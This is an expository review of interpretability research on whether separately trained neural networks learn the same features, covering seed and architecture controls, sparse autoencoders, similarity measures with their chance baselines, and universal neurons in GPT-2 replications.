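# Random seeds and different architectures as controls for convergence between neural networks

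## What a fair test of independent convergence has to rule out

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them slightly after each batch of examples to reduce the network's error. Nobody specifies which patterns the network should detect, but researchers who examine trained networks find internal signals that track recognisable ones, such as a curved edge in a photograph or a year in a sentence. Such a pattern, as the network represents it, is called a feature. Researchers often find the same features in networks that different groups trained separately.

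In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks trained from different random weights learn largely the same features, or radically different ones that perform equally well. If features recur, part of what researchers learn about the inside of one network also applies to its successors, and they don't have to start again with each one.

Biologists face the same problem when they compare species. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, call similar traits homologous if organisms inherited them from a common ancestor, and convergent if they arose separately. For example, C4 photosynthesis, a more efficient way for plants to fix carbon in hot climates, has arisen separately at least 61 times. Neural networks can inherit features too, through their weights. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg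 (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, where developers routinely take an existing model and train it further. Two models descended from the same base model may share a feature because the base model had it, which would make the feature homologous rather than convergent.

The biological analogy fits badly from here on. Developers merge models, so a network can have several parents. Two networks that start from different random weights have no ancestor, yet they often share the same architecture and all of their training text, a combination with no equivalent in any two plant lineages. The nearest biological term is parallelism, which one school reserves for similar traits produced by the same inherited developmental machinery. A related term is deep homology, in which separately evolved organs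 use the same old genes. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* gives the eyes of vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods as an example. These eyes are inherited at the level of genes but independent at the level of organs, and two networks of the same design are in much the same position. Convergence between networks therefore means that separately trained networks arrive at the same feature without inheriting it from common weights, and this definition does not specify why they do so.

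### Four things that can make two networks look alike

Inherited weights are the most obvious explanation and the easiest to remove, at least in principle: train the second network from scratch.

Shared data is harder to deal with. Language models read text through a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into words and pieces of words, so two models with the same text and tokenizer are exposed to the same regularities. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that overlap in training data and overlap in task were each associated with more similar representations, most strongly in combination. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) goes further and suggests that the universality of representations may come from universal structure in data. Whether this counts against convergence depends on the question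 being asked. Two networks that separately extract a regularity from the same text have still converged, because of the text. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase in this sense, for systems that develop the same representation under the same constraints of data and tokenization. But the shared feature may reflect a quirk of one corpus, and testing for that requires comparing networks trained on different corpora.

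The third explanation is a shared architecture. If two networks have the same layers in the same order, the same functions are easy or hard for both to compute, whatever their starting weights. The last explanation is the similarity measure. A search for a feature's best match among thousands of candidates always returns one, and some similarity scores are well above zero even for unrelated networks.

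Experimenters separate these explanations by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. The table lists the controls that studies commonly use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that breaks activations into candidate features.

| Control | What changes | What stays in common | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE seed | Random choices in training the SAE | The network under study and its activations | Whether the tool finds the same features twice |
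| New model seed | Starting weights, data order, or both | Architecture, data, tokenizer | Inherited weights, provided the starting weights really differ |
| New architecture | The design, and with it the starting weights | Ideally data and tokenizer | Dependence on one design |
| Altered data | Chosen statistics of the training text | Architecture and training method | Which regularity in the data a feature needs |
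| Untrained network | Training itself | Architecture and test inputs | Similarity present before any learning |

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) arranges the first three rows as nested circles. Changing the architecture also changes the starting weights, and any new network needs a new SAE, because the SAE learns from that network's activations. A raw score between two architectures therefore mixes disagreement from the architecture, the starting weights and the SAE training. The two seed controls estimate how much of that disagreement would occur even if the architecture stayed the same.

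### What a new seed changes

Computers produce random numbers by running a fixed procedure from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Training a network uses these numbers for at least two purposes, setting the starting weights and shuffling the training examples, so "seed" can refer to the seed used for either purpose or for both. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used a separate seed for each and measured how much each contributed to the variation in results.

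A seed that changes only the data order does not rule out the inherited-weights explanation, because both networks still start from the same weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public collection of seed variants for this kind of work, mostly changes both the starting weights and the data order. It contains nine new training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so two runs see different sequences as well as a different order. All the runs still draw on the Pile, the same 300-billion-token collection of English documents.

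Some later PolyPythia variants were meant to isolate one factor at a time. The released "weight-seed" models should have differed in their starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that these models did not use different seeds for those weights. They retrained two such models themselves. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that PolyPythia runs which differ "only in weight initialization" behave very consistently, and that data order may matter somewhat more. If those runs were the released weight-seed models, their consistency is no evidence about the effect of starting weights.

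Tang and colleagues also give a rough idea of how long the effect of shared starting weights can last. They trained one model, the teacher, to prefer a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. They then counted how often the student's preference exceeded that of every control student. Among small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, in 47% when they shared starting weights but differed in data order, and in 16% when they shared data order but differed in starting weights. A second family, OLMo, did not show the same gap: the rate was 37% for models with the same starting weights and different corpora, and 48% for models with different starting weights and the same corpus. These figures measure how a preference passes between models rather than how many features they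 share, but they are still a reason to use different starting weights and to check that they differ.

A properly run model seed control shows that a feature does not depend on one particular set of starting weights. The models still share an architecture, data, tokenizer and training objective, so any of these may have produced the feature.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A test of convergence has to specify which parts of the networks it compares. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Neurons were the natural first choice for comparison, but in language models a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations.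 These directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. A space of 768 dimensions holds only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once.

Sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions. In the form that Wang and colleagues used, an SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes, for each unit $i$ of a large dictionary,

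$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\text{enc}}\cdot x+b_i\right),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i^{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit is a latent. Its encoder vector $w_i^{\text{enc}}$ detects the feature, and its decoder vector $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ writes the feature back into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training rewards a reconstruction close to $x$ and penalises the sum of the $f_i(x)$, which keeps most latents silent on any given input. The networks in this study had activations of 768 numbers, and each SAE had 32 times as many latents, 24,576. The SAE also starts from random weights, and for that reason needs a seed control of its own: if two SAEs trained on one network disagree about what its features are, a disagreement between SAEs on two networks means little.

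These SAEs read the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds its result to. The stream is a convenient place to compare the study's two architectures, transformers and Mamba, because both have one, whereas Mamba has no clear counterpart to a transformer's neurons.

The architectures differ in how they carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A transformer uses attention. At each position it compares a query vector with a key vector from each position up to and including the current one, turns the comparisons into proportions, and adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in those proportions. The whole past stays available, at a cost that grows with the length of the text. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design from the 1990s, instead keeps a memory of fixed size. At each token, gates set how much of the memory to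 erase and how much to write, and the gates depend on the current token and on the network's own previous output. State space models such as Mamba also carry a state of fixed size. In simplified form the update is

$$h_i=F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1}+F_b(c_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, $c_i$ is the current input mixed with a few tokens just before it, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term fades the old state and the second adds new material. Both factors depend on the local input alone, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on what the layer has just computed. If the same feature turns up in all three designs, it can hardly owe its existence to attention.

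### Pairing features

One way to compare features is to run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations. For unit $i$ of network A and unit $j$ of network B, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation over the inputs. The score ignores scale, so that a unit with activations twice as large can still match perfectly. It also needs no common coordinates, which makes it usable across architectures.

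The other way is to compute the cosine of the angle between the latents' direction vectors, $\cos(u,v)=u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$. This measures how similar the two latents' contributions to the stream are in direction, regardless of how often they fire. The comparison is meaningful only if both vectors are in the same coordinate system, which is true of two SAEs on one network but not of two separately trained networks. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that reordering a layer's units and adjusting the outgoing weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. Neuron 12 in one network therefore has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another, and experimenters must first find a way to align the two spaces.

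Once the units of networks A and B have been scored against each other, they can be paired by semi-matching or matching. Semi-matching pairs each unit of A with its best partner in B, even if several units share the same partner. Matching uses each partner only once and picks the assignment with the highest total score. Suppose A has two units that respond to faces and B has one. A's first face unit correlates at 0.9 with B's face unit and 0.2 with another unit of B, while A's second correlates with the same two units at 0.8 and 0.3. Semi-matching gives scores of 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. Matching pairs A's second face unit with the other unit of B, giving scores of 0.9 and 0.3, an average of 0.6. Semi-matching measures whether B contains something similar to each unit of A, while matching measures whether the two sets of units correspond one to one. Semi-matching never gives a lower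 average than matching on the same scores, so two studies may disagree because they paired units differently.

Wang and colleagues use the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC), a semi-matching score that takes each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature. The score is directional, because the Mamba feature that best matches a Pythia feature may correlate more strongly with a different Pythia feature.

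### Scores for whole layers

Two further measures skip the pairing and compare the layers as wholes. Feed $n$ inputs to both networks. For each network, make an $n\times n$ table $K$ of the inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs, and centre it (subtract the row and column averages and add back the overall mean) to get $\bar K$. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

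$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle_F}{\lVert \bar K_A\rVert_F\,\lVert \bar K_B\rVert_F}.$$

The subscript $F$ means treating each table as one long list of numbers, so CKA is the cosine between the two lists. It equals 1 when the two networks arrange the inputs in the same geometry, up to rotation and scale.

Mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour overlap, m-KNN, is more local. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network A, then

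$$\text{m-KNN}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|,$$

the average fraction of neighbours that the two networks agree on. The two scores can come apart. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the case of a change that stretches all distances unevenly but keeps their order. Every neighbour set survives it, while CKA can fall. And since neither score names a feature, high values are compatible with a good many individual features that have no partner.

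### How high chance can reach

A similarity score needs a null baseline, the similarity one would expect without any learned convergence. For cosines, the simplest case is two unrelated random directions in $d$ dimensions. If the axes are rotated so that the first direction lies along one of them, the cosine is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine has mean zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 for $d=768$.

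But a search looks at many candidates and keeps the best. Among $N$ roughly normal draws, the expected largest lies no more than about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. With $N=24{,}576$ latents, $\ln N$ is 10.1 and the square root comes to 4.5, so

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}=4.5\times 0.036\approx 0.16.$$

This is an upper bound, and the average best match is closer to 0.15. The highest cosine that chance produces among all 604 million pairs between two such dictionaries should be only about 0.23, far below 0.7.

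That holds only for directions spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. Real activations are uneven, with a few directions usually carrying much of the variance, and decoder vectors fitted to them may cluster around those directions. If the vectors effectively occupied 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would rise to 0.1 and the best of 24,576 chance matches to around 0.4. Similarity also rises if the vectors all lean toward the same direction. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, two otherwise unrelated vectors have an average cosine of 0.25 with each other, even before any search for the best match.

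Correlations between latents can also be high by chance, because latents fire rarely. If one latent fires on five tokens and another fires on only one of those five, they correlate at about 0.45. By comparison, chance correlations over a million independent, well-behaved samples would have a standard deviation of only 0.001. Two latents may also agree closely because both respond to a comma. This agreement is real, but it concerns something very simple.

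Network width affects the chance level of some whole-layer scores but not others. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that m-KNN between unrelated representations averages $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, regardless of width. With ten neighbours and a thousand inputs, that is about 0.01. The chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. For unstructured random activations of width $d$ in both networks, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$. At a width of 768, that is about 0.43 with a thousand inputs and 0.07 with ten thousand. More effective dimensions therefore raise the chance level of CKA, although they lower it for cosines.

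Picking the best-matching layers adds to this. A transformer with 12 layers and a Mamba model with 24 have 288 possible pairs of layers, and the highest of 288 chance scores is above the average one. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling how the two networks' inputs are paired, recomputing the final score many times, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled results. They applied this correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which claims that networks of all kinds approach one common representation as they grow. The trend toward convergence largely disappeared when measured by CKA but remained when measured by neighbourhood overlap.

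Shi and colleagues dispute the first half. They argue that the loss can come from calibrating a maximum over layers, because the chance level of that maximum grows with effective dimension. In the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, but among language models at a fixed depth the calibrated trend kept its sign. A shuffled baseline is also easy to beat, because shuffling removes every link between the two networks' responses, including the link that exists because both process the same inputs in similar ways. Untrained networks have that link too, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones.

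## Four image networks that differ only in their starting weights

The model seed control goes back to 2015, when Li and colleagues trained four copies of one image network from four sets of random starting weights and compared what the copies had learned. They described the work as a first attempt at the question. Their network followed AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and then three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter's outputs at all positions form a channel. They counted each channel as one unit, so conv1 had 96 units and the other convolutional layers had 256 to 384 each.

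AlexNet's designers originally split some layers into two halves so that the network could run on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed the split because they wanted to study only the groupings that arise in training, not those imposed by the architecture.

All four networks learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They ranked the correct label first on 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84% of the validation images, so they were about equally accurate. Li and colleagues then ran the entire validation set through the networks, recorded each unit's activations at every image position, and correlated units in the same layer of different networks. Most of their published comparisons are between the first two networks, Net1 and Net2.

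### One unit against one unit

Under semi-matching, the best-matched conv1 units correlated with their partners at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. For most units, especially the well-matched ones, one-to-one matching gave the same partner. Li and colleagues also looked at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. The best pairs responded to nearly the same patches, while the worst-matched units had no single counterpart in the other network.

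Deeper layers matched less well. The table shows the share of Net1 units that had no correlation above 0.5 with any Net2 unit. It also shows the errors from a second experiment, which predicted each unit from several units of the other network.

| Layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Penalty $10^{-3}$ | Penalty $10^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
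| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

A conv4 unit has four times as many possible partners as a conv1 unit, so a lack of candidates doesn't explain the decline. Conv5 recovers a little, but three quarters of its units still have no partner above 0.5.

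Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so two units could be related in a more complicated way and still have a low correlation. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's value reduces uncertainty about another's, whatever the shape of the relationship. They estimated it by sorting 60,000 random activation samples into bins. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same and the other results were similar, so the choice of correlation seems to have made little difference.

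Matched units could still differ greatly in strength, which correlation does not measure. A conv2 unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in Net1, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 averaged about 27. Yet when Li and colleagues sorted each layer's average activations from highest to lowest, the curves for the four networks were much the same.

### Six filters against five

A unit without a good partner may still carry information that the other network has. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that uses six filters to span a subspace of human faces, while a second network spans the same subspace with five. The subspace consists of all weighted sums of the filters' outputs. One-to-one matching leaves the sixth filter with a partner that may have nothing to do with faces, which lowers the average score. But the second network has the same information, because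 each of the six filters is a weighted sum of its five filters.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends one-to-one matching to layers of unequal size by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners. This doesn't solve the problem here, because it gives the same score as one-to-one matching when the two layers are of equal size.

Li and colleagues instead predicted each unit of one network from a weighted sum of units in the other. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two layers, they looked for the weights $W$ that minimise

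$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|.$$

The second term, a LASSO penalty, drives most weights to zero when $\lambda$ is large. With $\lambda=0$ the prediction can use every unit, and as $\lambda$ grows it uses fewer.

In conv1, a penalty of $10^{-3}$ set most weights to zero but hardly raised the error. A somewhat stronger penalty gave an error of 0.235 and left an average of 4.7 Net1 units for predicting each unit. In conv2, the average was 2.5 units at a penalty of $10^{-3}$. One unit would be enough if each feature had its own unit in both networks, while a good prediction would need most of the units if features were spread over the whole layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the first two layers mix single-unit codes with codes spread over a few units.

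Li and colleagues' results for conv3 to conv5 are much harder to interpret. The strongest penalty leaves almost no information for the prediction to use, and the error is then about 0.5 in every layer. In conv4 and conv5, the error is about that high even without a penalty. But adding a moderate penalty lowered the conv5 error from 0.484 to 0.436, although an unpenalised prediction could have used the same weights. Training had probably not found the best mapping, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise. The high errors are therefore weak evidence that the deeper layers of the two networks contain different information.

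They used spectral clustering to find the third kind of alignment, groups against groups. They put the units of both networks into one graph and linked any two units, from the same network or different ones, whose correlation exceeded a threshold. If $M$ is the table of link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal table of each unit's total link strength, the eigenvectors of $D-M$ with the smallest eigenvalues place strongly linked units close together. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the units into groups. One group contained four units from Net1 and three from Net2 that all responded to green objects. Another contained diagonal-edge detectors from both networks, and some groups had units from only one network.

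From the sparse predictions and the clusters, Li and colleagues concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular basis vectors that span them. A basis is a minimal set of directions from which one can build every signal in the subspace, and the same subspace has many. Suppose that Net1 has two uncorrelated units $a_1$ and $a_2$ of equal variance, and Net2 has

$$b_1=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b_2=\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

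Either pair of units determines the other exactly, but no unit in Net1 has a correlation above 0.71 in absolute value with any unit in Net2. Real units can only approximate this because they usually set negative values to zero.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, derive the general version of this effect. A unit that mixes $n$ independent features equally correlates at only $1/\sqrt n$ with a unit devoted to one of them, or 0.58 for three features. As a test with a known answer, they also trained pairs of tiny networks from different seeds to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair combined even their shared features differently, and almost no neuron's mixture had a match above 0.5 in the other network. Replacing the neurons with SAE latents raised the one-to-one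 score sharply at 16 and 32 neurons, and brought it close to the correct value of 1 at 32. The score fell at 8 neurons, where the two networks had probably kept different features. SAEs don't fully solve the problem, since their latents can also share a subspace without sharing a basis.

### Subspaces with a cut-off

If units fail to match because each network uses its own basis, a comparison of subspaces ought to find more agreement. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, built such a comparison and found very little. They write the activations of neuron $x$ over all the inputs as one long vector $z_x$. A set of neurons $X$ in one network matches a set $Y$ in the other if, for every $x$ in $X$,

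$$\mathrm{dist}\left(z_x,\ \mathrm{span}(z_Y)\right)\le\varepsilon\lVert z_x\rVert,$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. In words, a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ has to reproduce each neuron in $X$ with an error of at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its length. An exact match has $\varepsilon=0$, but Wang and colleagues also tried several larger tolerances.

To find the largest match, Wang and colleagues' algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and deletes every neuron that the other layer can't reproduce. Each deletion leaves fewer neurons for reproducing the rest, so the algorithm repeats the check until there are no more neurons to delete. The score is the fraction of neurons that remain. For each network design, they trained five networks from different seeds. The designs came from two families of image networks, VGG and ResNet, and the training data were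 ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks.

Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output in some networks. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the networks having the same images at the input and the same correct answers at the output. Even in these layers, they found few small groups of neurons that matched on their own. They left open whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

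Their measure allows any weighted sum, which makes matching easier, but it is also strict, because partial agreement adds nothing to the score. Suppose each neuron in a layer correlates at 0.7 with its best weighted sum. Ignoring differences in average activation, the error is then $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}=0.71$ of each neuron's length. At a tolerance of 0.5, every neuron fails and the score is 0, whereas averaging the correlations would give 0.7.

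A later study of the same kind of network suggests that much of the result comes from the cut-off. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared networks trained from different seeds under three kinds of mapping, and averaged correlations without a cut-off. From loosest to strictest, the mappings were a linear mapping, which allows any weighted sums, a Procrustes mapping, which allows only rotations and reflections, and a mapping that only reorders the neurons. For VGG16 on ImageNet, which Wang and colleagues also tested, reordering alone gave scores between 0.29 and 0.75, depending on the layer. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because the two studies sampled the layers differently (Kapoor and colleagues used only the centre of each channel). Still, scores that high would be surprising if the layers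 had almost nothing in common.

Rotations aligned the networks nearly as well as unrestricted linear mappings, and reordering did worse than either. Changing the seed therefore mostly changed the orientation of the axes, as expected from Li and colleagues' account of shared subspaces.

### Learning rate and width

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, used a measure that ignores the choice of basis altogether. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for the weighted sum of units in one layer and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly. It then looks for the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, which produces a list of correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$. A plain average would count trivial directions as heavily as important ones, so Morcos and colleagues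 gave each direction a weight $\alpha_i$ for its share of the layer's activity and defined the distance between two layers as

$$d=1-\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i.$$

With this measure they compared 200 networks of identical design, trained on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates. Many of them reached similar accuracy, so comparing their performance would not have revealed the clusters. Because the learning rates varied too, this was not a pure seed control, but it shows a risk for such controls, since a training setting can make networks with the same architecture and data differ systematically.

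Morcos and colleagues varied only the seed in smaller groups of five networks. Later layers were more similar across networks trained on correct labels than across networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels, even though the memorising networks all had the same shuffled labels. Early layers were equally similar in both groups. Having to generalise seems to narrow the range of solutions, but the later layers of the generalising networks were still far from identical.

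Wider networks, with more filters in each layer, were also more alike. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found no such gain. They reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then measured the correlation between the two. It stayed almost constant up to 32 times the original width. Both studies used convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but of different designs. The most likely reason for the difference is that CCA gives a perfect score when two networks share a subspace, while reordering does so only when they also share axes. If so, widening the networks makes their subspaces more similar without making their individual neurons match any better.

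### Do the axes matter at all?

Networks trained from different seeds can work well with different axes, but not every set of axes works as well. Brown and colleagues tested random axes in a network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's signals, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. In a purely linear network the next layer could undo the rotation, but here the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which directions the neurons represent.

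To measure how closely the axes of networks trained from different seeds match, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations and matched its neurons again. For ResNet-18, the one-to-one scores across the layers ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. The match between individual neurons is therefore partly real, but a fair part of a one-to-one score would remain even if the axes were arbitrary. Li and colleagues had no such baseline, so a correlation of 0.5 in their data may be weaker evidence of a match between particular units than it seems. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the rotation made no detectable difference, and the networks shared no particular axes.

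The strictness of the measure can't explain one remaining disagreement. Brown and colleagues found that two untrained networks matched better under reordering than two trained ones at all but the narrowest width. Kapoor and colleagues found that untrained networks scored lower than trained ones under all three mappings, including reordering. The studies differ in dataset, architecture and how they sampled the layers, and neither isolates which of these is responsible. The kind of layer may also matter. Kapoor and colleagues found that training changed scores little in early convolutional layers, and sometimes lowered them, but raised the Procrustes score in the deeper half of the network nearly sixfold on average.

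Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. The later layers of the two networks then matched much better, neuron for neuron. Because the second network inherited part of its weights, the extra agreement is not independent convergence, but it does show how strongly the early layers constrain the later ones.

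Kapoor and colleagues' image networks also reached nearly all of their agreement between seeds during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. The researchers attribute the agreement mainly to the shared images and architecture, which stay the same when the seed changes, and much less to the final solution of the task.

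## Neurons that recur in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran a random seed control on replications of GPT-2, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers at Stanford had trained five copies of the small version and five of the medium version on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each copy started from different random weights.

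Gurnee and colleagues kept the architecture and the data the same to create the most favourable conditions for finding matches, so that the result would give a rough upper limit for networks that differ in more than the seed. They also suspected that recurring neurons are more likely to respond to only one thing. If so, researchers could use recurrence to find interpretable neurons without knowing in advance what to look for.

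The neurons in this study belong to the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. Each neuron takes the residual stream vector $x$ as input and computes an activation $\sigma(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x+b)$, where $\sigma$ is a smoothed version of ReLU. It then multiplies its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by that activation and adds the result to the stream. GPT2-medium has 24 feed-forward layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in all.

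Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens from the Pile through the models and correlated every neuron in model a with every neuron in models b, c, d and e, regardless of layer. For GPT2-medium, each pair of models has about 9.7 billion neuron pairs. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals and computed the correlations from those.

### Subtracting the best match among rotated neurons

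The highest of 98,304 correlations will be above zero even if nothing in the other model corresponds to the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore calculated an *excess correlation* for each neuron $i$ of model a, in four steps:

1. Find the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any neuron of model b.
2. Multiply the activations in each layer of model b by a matrix of random numbers. Each neuron's place is now taken by a random weighted sum of all the neurons in its layer, which amounts to an approximate rotation of the layer.
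3. Find the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any of these rotated units, and subtract it from the first result.
4. Do the same for models c, d and e, and average the four differences.

As a formula, with $\rho$ for correlations with real neurons and $\bar\rho$ for correlations with rotated ones,

$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right).$$

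There are as many rotated units as real ones, so the subtraction corrects for choosing the best of many candidates. It also removes agreement that doesn't depend on the neuron axes. For example, if a large share of a layer's neurons rise and fall together, many random mixtures of them will follow the same signal. A neuron in another model that also follows that signal will then have a low score after the subtraction.

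Subtracting the correlation found with rotated units removes little of the correlation between two matching neurons. Suppose neuron $i$ has an exact copy in model b, in a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. Each rotated unit contains only a little of the copy, so its correlation with neuron $i$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The highest correlation among 4,096 such units is about 0.06, and subtracting it from the copy's correlation of 1 leaves an excess of 0.94.

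As in any model seed control, a match may still come from the shared architecture or training text.

### Between one and five percent

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in model a were universal, which is 1.27%, though the paper gives the share as 1.23%. In GPT2-small the share was 4.16%. In conv4, the worst-matching layer of Li and colleagues' image networks, 8% of units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5, but those correlations had no baseline subtracted.

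Because the score is an average, a neuron could pass with excellent matches in two models and poor ones in the others, but this seems to be uncommon. For the universal neurons of GPT2-medium, the best match scored on average only 0.105 higher in the model with the closest match than in the model with the weakest. The best match also tended to be at a similar depth in the other network.

Before the nonlinearity, the values of a typical non-universal neuron follow a bell curve. A universal neuron's value is usually negative, so its output is close to zero, but occasionally the value is very high. One would expect this pattern from a neuron that detects a single, fairly rare feature. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, which are presumably useful to the network because they persisted even though training penalised them.

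To find out what the neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token with a yes or no, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation disappears once the label is known. Most of the neurons they could classify fall into a few families:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is common |
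|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's place in the text, whatever the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular place |
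| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | |

The alphabet neurons cover 18 of the 26 English letters. The semantic family is the hardest to test automatically, and Gurnee and colleagues expect they missed many interpretable neurons there.

Few of these families are surprising, since any language model can use information about which token is present, which came before it and how far along the text it is. The models could have spread this information over many neurons, but in these cases all five had neurons dedicated to it.

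### What the neurons do to the output

A neuron's output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ show how it affects the model's prediction. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ therefore approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. One neuron in GPT2-medium raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

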